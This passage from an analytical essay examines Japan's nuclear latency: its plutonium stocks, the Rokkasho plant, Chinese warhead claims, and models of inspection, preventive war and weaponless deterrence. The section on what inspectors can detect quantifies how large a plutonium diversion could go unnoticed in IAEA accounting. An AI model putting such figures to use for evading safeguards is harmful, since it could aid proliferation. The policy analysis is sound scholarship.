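A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and getting either is usually the slowest and most expensive step. A civilian nuclear industry can do much of this work. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 to a few per cent for reactor fuel, and the same technology can raise it to the level needed for weapons. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel as the reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel for use in new fuel or bombs.

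The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach measured nuclear latency by whether a country had enrichment or reprocessing plants. Their measure leaves out motive, so it cannot show which countries are hedging. Levite thought Japan was the most prominent case of hedging.

Japan has both kinds of plant. *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, a 2013 study by Samuels and Schoff, described it as the only country without nuclear weapons to have the full range of fuel-cycle technology. The civilian case for this technology dates from the 1950s. Japan has little fuel of its own, and planners hoped to recycle plutonium in fast breeder reactors, which produce more of it than they consume. The breeders never became commercial. Power companies instead mix plutonium with uranium to make mixed-oxide fuel (MOX) for ordinary reactors, though it costs more than fresh uranium fuel.

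Japan also has people with relevant skills. Samuels and Schoff found experts in shock waves, high-speed imaging and shaping explosives scattered across its companies and universities, and noted that some of these researchers speak at the same conferences as foreign weapons scientists. All of this work has civilian uses. Japan had much less experience working with plutonium metal, and none designing warheads.

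Japan's space programme could contribute to missiles. The large H-II rockets burn liquid fuel, which makes them poor weapons, but Japan has developed solid-fuel rockets since the 1950s, including the M-V, which could lift 1.8 tonnes. When the government decided in 2006 to end the M-V to save money, some members of parliament objected that Japan should keep the technology for its possible military value. A smaller solid-fuel rocket, Epsilon, first flew in 2013, but motors for an improved version exploded in ground tests in 2023 and 2024. A missile would also need a warhead that survived re-entry and hit its target. Japan's space rockets do not have to do either, though Japan has practised controlled re-entry.

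### The plutonium and the Rokkasho plant

At the end of 2025 Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium. About 9.9 tonnes of this was in Japan, according to JAIF, the country's nuclear industry association, which leaves about 34.5 tonnes in Britain and France. A year earlier, 8.6 tonnes was in Japan and 35.8 abroad, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2024* (2025). Of the plutonium then abroad, 21.7 tonnes was in Britain and 14.1 in France, according to *State of Separated Plutonium* (2025) by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power. Japan separated no plutonium in 2025, so the extra 1.3 tonnes at home must have come from Europe.

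The European stock exists because Japan could not reprocess enough spent fuel itself and sent much of it to British and French plants. The plutonium is supposed to come back as MOX, but few Japanese reactors use it. Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and had restarted only 13 by January 2026. Power companies loaded no new MOX in 2024 or 2025. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Research and Development Purpose Plutonium Utilization Plan* (2026) lists another 3.6 tonnes for research, with no use scheduled before spring 2029.

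The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2025) says that Japan holds no plutonium without a specific purpose, and that since 2018 its policy has been to reduce the stock. But the total has hardly changed since the end of 2011, when it was 44.3 tonnes.

Japan's plutonium stockpile could start to grow if the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, in the far north of the main island, starts operating. At full capacity, the plant would separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and in fifteen months it would produce as much as Japan now holds at home. By 2013 it had cost about $22 billion and was twenty years behind schedule, according to Acton's *A Realistic Approach to Solving Japan's Plutonium Problem* (2015). In August 2024 the plant's owner postponed completion for the 27th time, to the fiscal year ending in March 2027.

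Japan has promised not to accumulate surplus plutonium, but Acton pointed out that the promise is weak because it has no time limit. Plutonium that a company plans to burn in thirty years does not count as surplus. Acton wanted Japan to run Rokkasho only as fast as the country's reactors could use the output, and to burn any new plutonium within about five years.

### Does 44.4 tonnes mean 5,500 warheads?

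Chinese state media repeatedly claimed in 2026 that Japan had enough plutonium to make about 5,500 nuclear warheads. The Chinese army's newspaper, PLA Daily, printed the figure in March (EurAsian Times, 2026), and Global Times repeated it on 2 December in *Japan one step from crossing nuclear red line* (2026).

The number matches 44,400 kilograms of plutonium divided by 8 kilograms, which is 5,550. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb, allowing for some waste in manufacture. The agency uses this figure to decide how much missing material its inspectors should be able to notice, not to predict the size of an arsenal.

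Britain and France hold more than three-quarters of the plutonium counted in this division. Qiao Linsheng, a historian quoted in People's Daily's *日本拥核问题已是现实威胁，专家评析* (2026), argued that Japan could in theory turn the European stock into weapons as quickly as the stock at home. It is hard to see how, since Britain and France would first have to agree to ship bomb material to a country that was breaking its treaty promises. By the same division, the 9.9 tonnes in Japan would be enough for about 1,240 weapons, which is close to the 1,000 that the American physicist Frank von Hippel estimated in 2013, when the domestic stock was slightly smaller.

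The plutonium is also less pure than weapons designers prefer, because it comes from power reactors. The American energy department has said that reactor-grade plutonium can make reliable weapons, but Samuels and Schoff thought using it would cause Japan extra difficulty and delay. They expected Japan to choose enriched uranium instead, in which case the size of the plutonium stock would hardly matter. Any plutonium that has come back to Japan as MOX would need more processing before use in a weapon.

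Japan would then have to make the warheads, and it has no plant for producing their plutonium cores. During the Cold War, the main US plant produced more than a thousand cores a year. At a thousand a year, making 5,500 cores would take five and a half years. The more recent US goal is 80 a year, which the country has struggled to reach, and at that rate 5,500 would take 69 years.

Experienced designers can make a weapon with less than 8 kilograms of plutonium, which would raise the count. Even the corrected figure of 1,240 warheads would be twice the size of China's force, which bne IntelliNews' *Asia's nuclear arms race stops being hypothetical* put at some 600. Japan has far more plutonium than it would need for any plausible arsenal, so a shortage of material would not stop it from building one.

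### What inspectors can detect

Japan ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976, and the IAEA applies safeguards to all the country's nuclear material under that treaty. Inspectors compare the operators' accounts with their own measurements, put seals on containers and install cameras. In 1998 Japan also signed an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice. Hughes (2007), in *Why Japan Will Not Go Nuclear (Yet)*, cites a report that Japan took up as much as a third of the agency's budget.

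These checks work well on things that inspectors can count, such as sealed cans and fuel assemblies. A reprocessing plant is harder to check because the plutonium passes through it in solution, some of it sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste, and every measurement has an error. If the accounts for a plant the size of Rokkasho were uncertain by 1 per cent over a year, the uncertainty would be 1 per cent of 8 tonnes, which is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. For the agency to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the loss would have to be about 3.3 times the uncertainty, which is 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities.

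Inspectors can improve on this by measuring more often. One per cent of a month's output is about 7 kilograms, so they could detect a sudden loss of about 22 kilograms. They also use cameras and radiation monitors, because a thief would have to get the plutonium out of the building as well as hide the loss in the accounts.

In 2003 Japan's government said that the country's older reprocessing plant, at Tokai, had separated 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than calculated, a gap of about 3 per cent. Officials later attributed most of this to losses in waste and to radioactive decay. There is no sign that anyone took the plutonium, but for years the accounts alone could not have ruled that out.

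A well-prepared government might also have bomb parts before inspectors detected that plutonium was missing. The IAEA estimates that a state with the right facilities ready could turn plutonium oxide into metal bomb parts in one to three weeks, while the agency aims to detect missing separated plutonium within a month.

Ordinary accounting would miss weapons work that involves no nuclear material, such as design calculations or explosives tests. Small experiments can escape notice too. South Korean scientists enriched a little uranium almost to weapons grade in 2000, and the agency learned of it when South Korea admitted it four years later. Safeguards also do not stop a government from changing its policy. A member can withdraw from the treaty with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

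In January 2026 the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and an institute linked to China's state nuclear company went further, alleging in a report that Japan might already have made weapons-grade plutonium in secret. According to EurAsian Times' *Japan Secretly Building Nukes, Could Go Nuclear Overnight Under Takaichi's Policy Shift* (2026), they relied on a 1994 Greenpeace estimate that the Joyo experimental reactor had probably produced about 40 kilograms of such plutonium before a change to its core that year. Even if the estimate is right, it shows only what the reactor produced, and the report seems to offer no evidence of a secret weapons effort beyond the technical possibility of one.

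### Why estimates of the time range from days to a decade

Published estimates of how quickly Japan could build a nuclear weapon vary widely. The most alarming comes from Dai Huaicheng of the Chinese arms control association, quoted in a Russian news report, *В Китае предупредили о возможных ядерных амбициях Токио* (Mamaev, 2026). According to Militarnyi's *China Accuses Japan of Developing Nuclear Weapons*, the Chinese report of January also mentions Japanese officials who spoke in the 1990s of building a bomb in 183 days. Samuels and Schoff collected most of the longer estimates.

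| Estimate | Who made it | What Japan would have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| "Virtually overnight" | Joe Biden, 2016 | Not specified |
| Some tens of days | Dai Huaicheng, 2026 | Thousands of warheads, "theoretically" |
| 183 days | Japanese officials in the 1990s | One bomb |
| Six months to a year | Several outside studies | A nuclear weapon |
| Three to five years or more | Secret Japanese government study, 2006 | Trial production of a small warhead |
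| At least ten years | Other outside studies | A force able to survive an attack |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a finished nuclear capability. A single crude device needs only material, a design and a workshop. A warhead small enough for a missile needs more development and probably some testing, and Japan has no suitable test site. A force that could survive a Chinese first strike would need secure communications and either hidden launchers or missile submarines. Japan has good conventional submarines, but none that can launch ballistic missiles.

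The estimates also start from different points. Dai's tens of days are close to the IAEA's figure for making metal parts, which assumes that the facilities exist and the staff have tested the process. If Japan had secretly built and tested such a workshop, a first bomb within months would be believable. Without one, the secret study of 2006 is probably the best guide, because the people who produced it had access to Japanese officials and industry and were estimating the time needed to make a weapon a military could use. They may have overstated the difficulty, since a government that did not want a bomb had reason to prefer a long estimate.

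Japan would need a useful number of weapons, so conversion would more likely take several years than several months. Its neighbours would probably notice early. Albessard (2026), in *Japan and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks it inconceivable that Japan could hide such a programme from China, North Korea and Russia. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026), in *Tokyo's Nuclear Dilemma*, argue that China would have an opportunity to attack or coerce Japan after discovering the programme and before Japan had a usable force. The danger would continue after the first bomb, because a few warheads would be a poor match for China's arsenal.

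### Did Japan keep the option deliberately?

Samuels and Schoff argue that Japan has kept open the option of making nuclear weapons, and some of their best evidence comes from the government's own papers. In 1957 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi had government lawyers declare that the constitution, which renounces war, allowed nuclear weapons for self-defence, and later cabinets have kept that view. In 1969 a foreign ministry planning paper said that Japan should keep the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons, whether or not it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A former official who had helped prepare the paper told Hughes that this position had significant support in the ministry and in parliament.

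Takuya Kubo, a senior defence official, explained the reasoning in a 1971 memo. Kubo thought a Japanese bomb would be nearly useless, because the country was too small and crowded to gain from a nuclear exchange. But he argued that if Japan could develop "considerable nuclear armament capability at any time", the United States would worry about the spread of nuclear weapons and keep protecting Japan. The option was meant to influence an ally at least as much as an enemy, so the Americans had to know about it.

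Japanese politicians have continued to link nuclear power to the capacity to make weapons. After Fukushima, when Japan was considering giving up nuclear power, Defence Minister Satoshi Morimoto said that the industry provided a latent deterrent. Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, wanted to keep commercial reactors because they would let Japan make a warhead quickly.

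Hughes instead sees reprocessing as one of Japan's responses to its constant worry about energy supply, along with investment in foreign oil fields, alternative fuels and efficiency. Other governments considered reprocessing a sensible goal in the 1960s. The ministries and companies that run Japan's nuclear industry would lose a great deal from a weapons programme, because the country's uranium suppliers require peaceful use. When politicians called for a debate on nuclear weapons in 2006, the industry objected even to the discussion. Hughes concludes that Japan has never carried out hedging as a coherent national strategy, but concedes that the evidence does not rule hedging out. Successive governments, for example, took care that the constitution would not bar nuclear weapons.

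Energy policy better explains why Japan started reprocessing than why it continued after the breeder reactors failed. Acton attributes the continuation to local politics. The government promised Rokkasho village and the surrounding Aomori prefecture that it would remove about 3,000 tonnes of spent fuel if it ever abandoned reprocessing, but it has nowhere to put the fuel. The storage pools at Japan's reactors are small, and until at least 2015 power companies could not legally spend their waste funds on burying spent fuel they had not reprocessed. Aomori's governor also threatened to block shipments of Japanese nuclear waste returning from Europe. In 2012 the government seriously considered ending the Rokkasho project but gave up the idea under this pressure.

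This account is persuasive because it requires no secret plan, and because a government that was hedging carefully would probably have kept the M-V rocket, brought more of its plutonium home and built up experience with plutonium metal. Japan instead ended the rocket program to save money, left most of the plutonium in Europe and in 2001 cut back its work on enriching uranium with lasers. Samuels and Schoff could reply that Kubo's kind of hedge needs only enough capability to worry Washington, and that working on bomb components would have broken Japan's treaty promises. Neither reply explains why Japan would spend more than $20 billion on Rokkasho when it already had more plutonium than such a hedge required.

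Between 1968 and 1970, before Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, experts working for the cabinet's research office examined the technical and strategic case for a bomb and concluded that building one would not be in the national interest. The defence agency revisited the question in 1994 and 1995, after the end of the Cold War had removed the original reason for American protection. Its planners considered a worst case in which the American alliance had ended and the treaty had collapsed. Even then they advised against nuclear weapons, because Japan was densely populated and depended on trade, which a nuclear arms race would disrupt.

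Japan's government has repeatedly studied whether to build nuclear weapons, so it evidently thinks the answer might change. This gives some support to the hedging view. But the known studies all reached the same conclusion, and their readers were officials who had no need of a public excuse.

Albessard (2022), in *Japan's Nuclear Latency*, takes a position between Hughes and the hedging view. He argues that Japan cultivates its latency as diplomatic leverage, to restrain China and North Korea and to press the United States for stronger guarantees. In his more cautious 2026 paper, he writes that nobody can prove a coordinated strategy at the highest level and warns against reading too much into politicians' remarks. Diplomatic leverage doesn't require such a strategy, however. A foreign minister can remind Washington of what the nuclear industry makes possible even if the industry was built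 for electricity and survives because of a promise to Aomori.

The timing of some remarks supports this. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, Foreign Minister Taro Aso called for a debate on nuclear weapons. The American secretary of state soon visited Tokyo and reaffirmed the commitment to defend Japan, and Aso later said that this assurance had been the most important thing. She may have come because of the test alone, so the episode does not prove that Aso's call for a debate worked.

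### The debate under Takaichi

In November 2025, the month after she became prime minister, Sanae Takaichi declined to confirm that a review of national security policy would leave Japan's three non-nuclear principles unchanged. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced the principles in 1967, when he pledged that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. He privately called the principles nonsense. Parliament adopted them as a resolution in 1971, but they have never been law.

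In December 2025 an unnamed adviser told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons. Takaichi later reaffirmed the principles, and in February 2026 said she personally did not approve of sharing American nuclear weapons as some NATO countries do. In July Montgomery and Yoshihara noted that her defence minister had recently called for an open debate. By December, according to Global Times, the government was planning to drop a reference to the principles from its rules on arms exports and was considering exceptions to let nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency. Global Times is hostile to Japan and was describing only plans, but the exceptions would be consistent with Takaichi's view in 2024, when she wrote that the ban on bringing in nuclear weapons was unrealistic.

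The emergency exception concerns US-owned weapons, and allowing them into a Japanese port would not bring Japan any closer to making its own. It therefore does not support Global Times's conclusion that Japan was one step from becoming a nuclear power. The idea dates back to at least 2010, when a foreign minister from a rival party said that a government might have to allow it in a crisis. Albessard sees the debate mainly as an attempt to strengthen the American alliance at a time when Donald Trump's policies have made many Japanese doubt it.

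Attitudes are still changing. A Nikkei poll published in December 2025 found 46 per cent in favour of keeping the three principles and 39 per cent in favour of revising the ban on bringing weapons in. In February 2026, 37 per cent of members of the lower house thought Japan should explore nuclear sharing, up 12 points from the previous survey. These numbers again concern American weapons. Support for a Japanese bomb was much lower in 1999, when only 7 per cent wanted one even if the alliance ended.

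### A declared capacity with an uncertain purpose

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows its members to enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection, and Japan declares that it does both. The Soviet Union, by contrast, secretly kept a reserve plant at Stepnogorsk that a treaty banned. One of China's two main accusations is that Japan has secret weapons-grade plutonium, which inspectors could in principle settle by finding it. The other concerns Japan's declared stockpile of 44.4 tonnes of plutonium, where inspectors can only confirm an amount that nobody disputes.

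More openness would help a little. Since releasing its figures for the end of 2022, Japan has published less detail about which organisation holds how much plutonium and at what stage of processing, as Matsukubo complains in *Reference Material*. Japan could easily restore the detail, but that would not show China what the plutonium was for.

Even the Japanese government's private files might not show whether Japan would build a bomb. Officials wrote in 1969 that Japan should keep the potential to make one, and other officials advised against making one in 1970 and 1995. China worries about a decision that a future cabinet would take, perhaps after an American withdrawal, and its members may not yet know what they would do. China can watch for the steps that would have to follow such a decision, such as giving notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, removing plutonium from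 inspected stores or building a plant to work plutonium metal.

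## What rivals do when they cannot tell a state's purpose

China cannot tell whether a future Japanese government will build a bomb. Like any rival in that position, it can press for inspections, attack before the weapons exist, build a matching capacity, or accept the risk. Governments often combine these responses. In the 1990s the United States backed inspections in Iraq, bombed suspected sites, and accepted the remaining doubt.

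### Inspection and international ownership

In January 1946 the American secretary of state set up a committee under Dean Acheson to plan the control of atomic energy. Its board of consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants thought it unrealistic to rely on a treaty that simply outlawed atomic weapons, and they also rejected one that relied on inspectors to enforce the ban.

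*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that inspection alone could not police "the element of rivalry" between nations, because nuclear power and nuclear bombs need much the same plants. If countries ran these plants themselves, each would want to stay close to a bomb in case the others were doing the same, and inspectors would have to judge each country's intentions. Inspection would also need a large staff of good scientists, few of whom would want to spend their careers checking other people's work.

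The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Countries could keep safer work, such as medical research. Any government that mined uranium for itself would be breaking the rules, whatever its reasons. Inspectors would no longer have to establish what a plant was for, only who was running it.

However, the Authority could not have defended its plants against the army of the country they were in. The consultants therefore wanted to spread the plants among the main powers, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize the plants on their own. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) describes this as an early plan for potential weapons to deter actual ones. The United States put a version of the scheme to the United Nations in June 1946.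 The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the Authority was working.

International ownership was at least conceivable for a new industry with few plants, but nobody could have bought all the world's chemical works. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, leaves them with their owners. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Governments must declare plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. Phosgene, for example, which was used as a war gas in 1915, is now used to make plastics. A company may make as much of it as it can sell, but its government must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year. Governments must also declare most plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of ordinary organic chemicals,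 which would include a large dye works.

International inspectors visit a sample of these plants. They usually give an ordinary plant five days' notice and spend about a day there, checking that the declaration is accurate and that no banned chemicals are present. The owner can restrict their access to protect trade secrets. Before the pandemic, inspectors made about 240 industrial inspections a year among roughly 5,000 plants, or about one visit per plant every twenty years on average. Plants handling the riskier chemicals were visited more often.

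The chemical industry found these inspections tolerable, and American manufacturers lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. But the inspections are a weak check on latent capacity. A plant that could switch to making war gas in six weeks would pass them all, because it would be making nothing illegal. Routine inspections also do not find small secret programmes. In September 2017 the inspectors' organisation confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later someone used a Russian-developed nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed the Russian state. Members can demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member did so in the treaty's first twenty-five years.

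### Why an innocent state may refuse

Even a state with nothing to hide may be right not to try to end the suspicion by opening all its sites to inspection. As Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, access wide enough to verify a deal may also help the other side win a war.

They model this as a bargain between a state that could arm and a rival that watches it. Inspection has to be good enough that cheating does not pay. Leaving out the discount for future gains, the condition is

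[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the rival detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the rival can offer for keeping the deal, G is what the state gains by having the weapon instead of being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. Suppose S is 20, G is 80 and k is 4. The rival then needs at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting the work if λ is 0.2, and about a 73 per cent chance if λ is 0.25. So a modest increase in the speed of conversion can require much closer inspection.

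Access also has an upper limit, because beyond some point the rival would do better to use what it has learned and attack. A deal is possible only if verification requires less access than that. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection revealed nothing else of military value, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect inspection, the rival would learn of any cheating at once and be no worse off than without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

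In Iraq before 2003, the office responsible for hiding weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but an inspector who toured them could learn how to kill him. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Recordings of his meetings show him and his officials discussing this danger, and Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at sites like these. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

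The recordings are good evidence that Saddam feared the inspectors. It is less certain that complete access would have satisfied Washington. Coe and Vaynman point out that the Iraq Survey Group established the truth, but in a conquered country and with a freedom no inspection agreement would have allowed.

Britain had a different reason to refuse inspections between the wars. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some of its stocks had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only because other countries did not know. If France had learned how weak Britain was, it would have had little reason to trust Britain's promise of help against Germany. But France would not accept limits on armies and air forces without inspections, because a country could quickly turn civilian aircraft and reservists into military forces. The two countries reached no agreement.

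Narrower inspections sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors searching for medium-range missiles be allowed to go anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty instead gave each side continuous access to one missile factory. At the Soviet plant, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles.

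Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be safer at sites that civilian firms own, especially in countries with a free press, because these sites hold few military secrets. This is encouraging for owners of ordinary factories, but less so where the armed forces and the civilian economy both depend on the technology, as in the "dead zone" that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

### Attacking without proof

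Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, ask when a state will attack to stop a rival from arming. They find that peace prevails if everyone can see the decision to arm, because a state has no reason to start if it knows its rivals would attack before it finished. Hidden arming removes this restraint, because the state may hope to finish its weapons before its rivals find out. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

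Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state is secretly converting its factories to make weapons. If the state is doing so and the rival does not stop it, the rival will lose 100 units of whatever it values. Going to war would certainly stop any conversion, but the rival would lose 40 units.

- Waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 = 30, which is less than 40, so an attack does not pay.
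- If the weapons would do twice the damage, waiting costs 0.3 × 200 = 60, and an attack does pay.

The evidence is the same in both cases. The break-even probability is the cost of the war divided by the loss, which is 40 per cent in the first case and 20 per cent in the second. The rival therefore goes to war in the second case, even though it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the state is converting nothing. If a weapon is dangerous enough, a government may attack on a suspicion too weak to persuade a court.

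The example favours attacking because it assumes certain success, which few attacks have. If the loss is 200 and the attack has a 50 per cent chance of success, it prevents an expected loss of only 30, so it is again not worth 40. To be worthwhile, it would need to succeed more than two-thirds of the time. Bombing may also only delay a programme, and may persuade an undecided government to build weapons.

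Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. A country facing a powerful enemy will usually be too frightened to arm, so more of the suspects are innocent, but the enemy can still attack at little loss to itself. They apply this argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Coe and Vaynman add that hidden information should not cause a war by itself, because the suspect could reveal it, so war also requires that the suspect be afraid to let inspectors in.

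### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran said that its nuclear programme was peaceful, and like Japan it could lawfully enrich uranium under inspection. But American intelligence and the IAEA had concluded that Iran ran an organised weapons project until 2003. By May 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far above the level of reactor fuel. With a little more enrichment, that would be enough for nine or ten bombs by the IAEA's usual measure.

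Iran's rivals knew about its uranium because inspectors were measuring it, but they did not know what Iran's leaders meant to do with it. In March 2025 the American director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorised restarting the project suspended in 2003. Israel attacked on 13 June, saying that Iran had recently taken steps towards a weapon. Within days the head of the IAEA said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire took hold two days later.

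Israel could have accepted the American assessment and still attacked. A government that expects an enemy's bomb to do it ten times as much harm as a war will attack if it puts the chance of the enemy getting a bomb above 10 per cent and thinks a war will prevent that. Israel is a small country, and Iranian leaders had often called for its destruction. The likely harm from a war had also fallen, since Israel had damaged Iran's air defences in October 2024 and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon.

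The June strikes left outsiders knowing less about the programme. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but in November the agency reported that it still could not verify what had happened to the enriched uranium. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Neither had published proof that Iran had decided to build a bomb, and the last full measurements of its uranium were more than eight months old.

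Iran is an imperfect test of Debs and Monteiro's theory. Israel had other reasons to fight, including Iran's ballistic missiles. Much of what Iran did to alarm its enemies was also visible, and under the theory that visibility should have deterred it. Iran may have believed that it could stop just short of whatever would provoke an attack. If so, it misjudged that point, or its enemies moved it as they stood to lose less from a war.

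### When factories deter factories

A rival that will neither attack nor trust the other side can prepare to make the same weapons, as Lefebure wanted the Allies to do by building up their dye industries. The fullest debate about this response concerns a world where nuclear weapons have been abolished but people still know how to make them.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, examined a disarmed world in a 1962 article, *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*, and again in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009). In the later article, he argued that it is better to ask how many weapons a country could produce, and by when, than whether it "has" the bomb. He suggested that Switzerland had no army to speak of but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today.

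By that standard, disarmament would leave every former nuclear power with some capacity to make nuclear weapons. A crisis would set off a race to rebuild them, since each government would have to assume that the others were rearming. The first to finish could bomb its enemies' nuclear plants, or threaten to do so unless they admitted its inspectors. Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence* compares these plants to the king in chess, in passages reprinted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026). A country could win by keeping its own plants and destroying the enemy's, perhaps with commandos or ordinary explosives.

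Schelling's model was the summer of 1914, when European armies depended on reservists and railways. A government that called up its reserves as a precaution seemed to its neighbours to be about to attack, and could not easily stop halfway. He thought the result would have been different if the main powers had been islands. An invader would have had to cross the sea against a defender with plenty of warning, so nobody would have gained much by moving first.

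The writer Jonathan Schell drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, proposing in *The Abolition* (1984) that countries destroy their nuclear weapons but keep regulated preparations for making them. Under this "weaponless deterrence", he wrote, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". A country that broke the agreement would gain nothing, because its opponents would soon rearm.

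Ford sets out the main objections. Kenneth Waltz, a scholar of international relations, held that only finished weapons deter, because a country could seize territory before its victim had rearmed and then dare the victim to start a nuclear war over the loss. The strategist Herman Kahn thought somebody would hide a few bombs. A few extra bombs change little among countries with large arsenals, but they could be decisive in a disarmed world. Kahn still valued the ability to rearm quickly, because it reduced what a country could gain by cheating on more modest agreements.

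Michael Mazarr, who edited a book on such "virtual" arsenals, replied that governments were unlikely to fire their weapons as fast as they assembled them. Ford finds this too trusting, because a country with a brief monopoly would have a strong reason to use it before its opponent caught up. Bollfrass, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in 2009, answered Schelling more directly, arguing that a few nuclear weapons are not much use for defeating armies and that major powers that had agreed to disarm would already have accepted this. They would therefore be less eager to rearm in a crisis and less frightened if a rival did. This is reasonable, but it assumes that governments would hold to that view while losing a war.

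Much depends on timing. In the table below, state A begins converting its civilian industry, and state B notices two months later and immediately begins its own conversion.

| A's conversion time | B's conversion time | Time B has before A is armed | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 24 months | 22 months | 2 months |
| 1 month | 1 month | None; B notices a month too late | 2 months |
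| 6 months | 12 months | 4 months | 8 months |

When both states convert their factories slowly, A gets only a short lead and B has almost two years to protest, find allies or strengthen its defences, so both governments can wait and see. When both convert quickly, A's lead is just as short, but B learns of the conversion only after A has weapons. B may then decide it must keep its factories ready all the time or convert at the first rumour. Unequal speeds are worse still, because the slower state has to worry about every crisis and may attack early to make up for its disadvantage.

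A two-month lead matters only if A can do something decisive with it. The first tanks from a new factory would not stop B from building its own, but a few nuclear weapons could destroy B's plants and make the lead permanent. Latent capacity on both sides is therefore most stable when conversion is slow, early output is of little use, and the factories are too numerous or too well protected for one attack to destroy. Stability also improves if either side can halt a conversion without being worse off than before it began. Mobilizing reservists in 1914 did not meet that condition, and converting a car industry might not either if it had scrapped its old tooling.

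India and Pakistan nearly provided a test of weaponless deterrence. In 1993 the director of the CIA said that both could assemble nuclear weapons within a very short time, and they fought no major war in the years before they tested weapons openly in 1998. But they had the parts for bombs, which put them much closer to having weapons than a factory would, and both eventually assembled them. The United States has used Schell's logic more cautiously. Ford notes that several administrations treated the ability to make new warheads as a reason to keep fewer in reserve, though none proposed to rely on that ability alone.

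### Accepting the risk, and the limits of deniability

Rivals usually accept the risk. A large economy's neighbours seldom respond merely because it could make many weapons, though they may watch for signs of conversion, store some weapons of their own or find an ally. Accepting the risk is sensible when the danger is small or remote, and in Coe and Vaynman's model a state tolerates its rival's arming if fighting or matching it would leave the state worse off. Accepting the risk can also go badly wrong. Britain and France repeatedly learned about German rearmament in the 1920s and did little, when acting would have required far less of them than it did by 1939.

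A state that relies on deniability hopes its rivals will make this choice. Its civilian explanation can help, but less than the word "deniability" suggests. An innocent owner and a guilty one would both say the factory makes tractors, so saying it should hardly change a rival's opinion. Real customers and sensible production levels are better evidence because they are harder to fake. At best they keep suspicion from rising, and they do not reduce the damage that weapons made there could do.

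In the earlier example, an undisguised arms factory might make the rival certain of the danger, while a convincing civilian business keeps its estimate at 30 per cent. If the possible loss is 100, the civilian business prevents an attack, because the rival expects to lose 30 by waiting and 40 by going to war. If the possible loss is 200, the expected loss from waiting rises to 60 and the rival attacks anyway. Deniability therefore protects a modest capacity better than a large one. An owner who keeps expanding a convertible industry may become a target without ever deciding to make a weapon.

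If a state attacks without proof, allies may refuse to join and other governments may condemn it. The United States still bombed Al-Shifa on the basis of a single soil sample and invaded Iraq over the objections of France and Germany. In both cases, the country attacked was too weak to retaliate effectively, and the United States was judging its own evidence.

Japan has enough separated plutonium at home for more than a hundred times as many bombs as Iran's enriched uranium could have supplied in 2025, yet nobody has bombed Japan over it. Japan's rivals probably think it less likely than Iran to build a weapon, and its long record with inspectors gives them some reason to. But attacking Japan would also mean a war with the United States, which China would have to consider even if it did not believe Japan's explanation for the plutonium.

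## Robots, drones and ships made by civilian industry today

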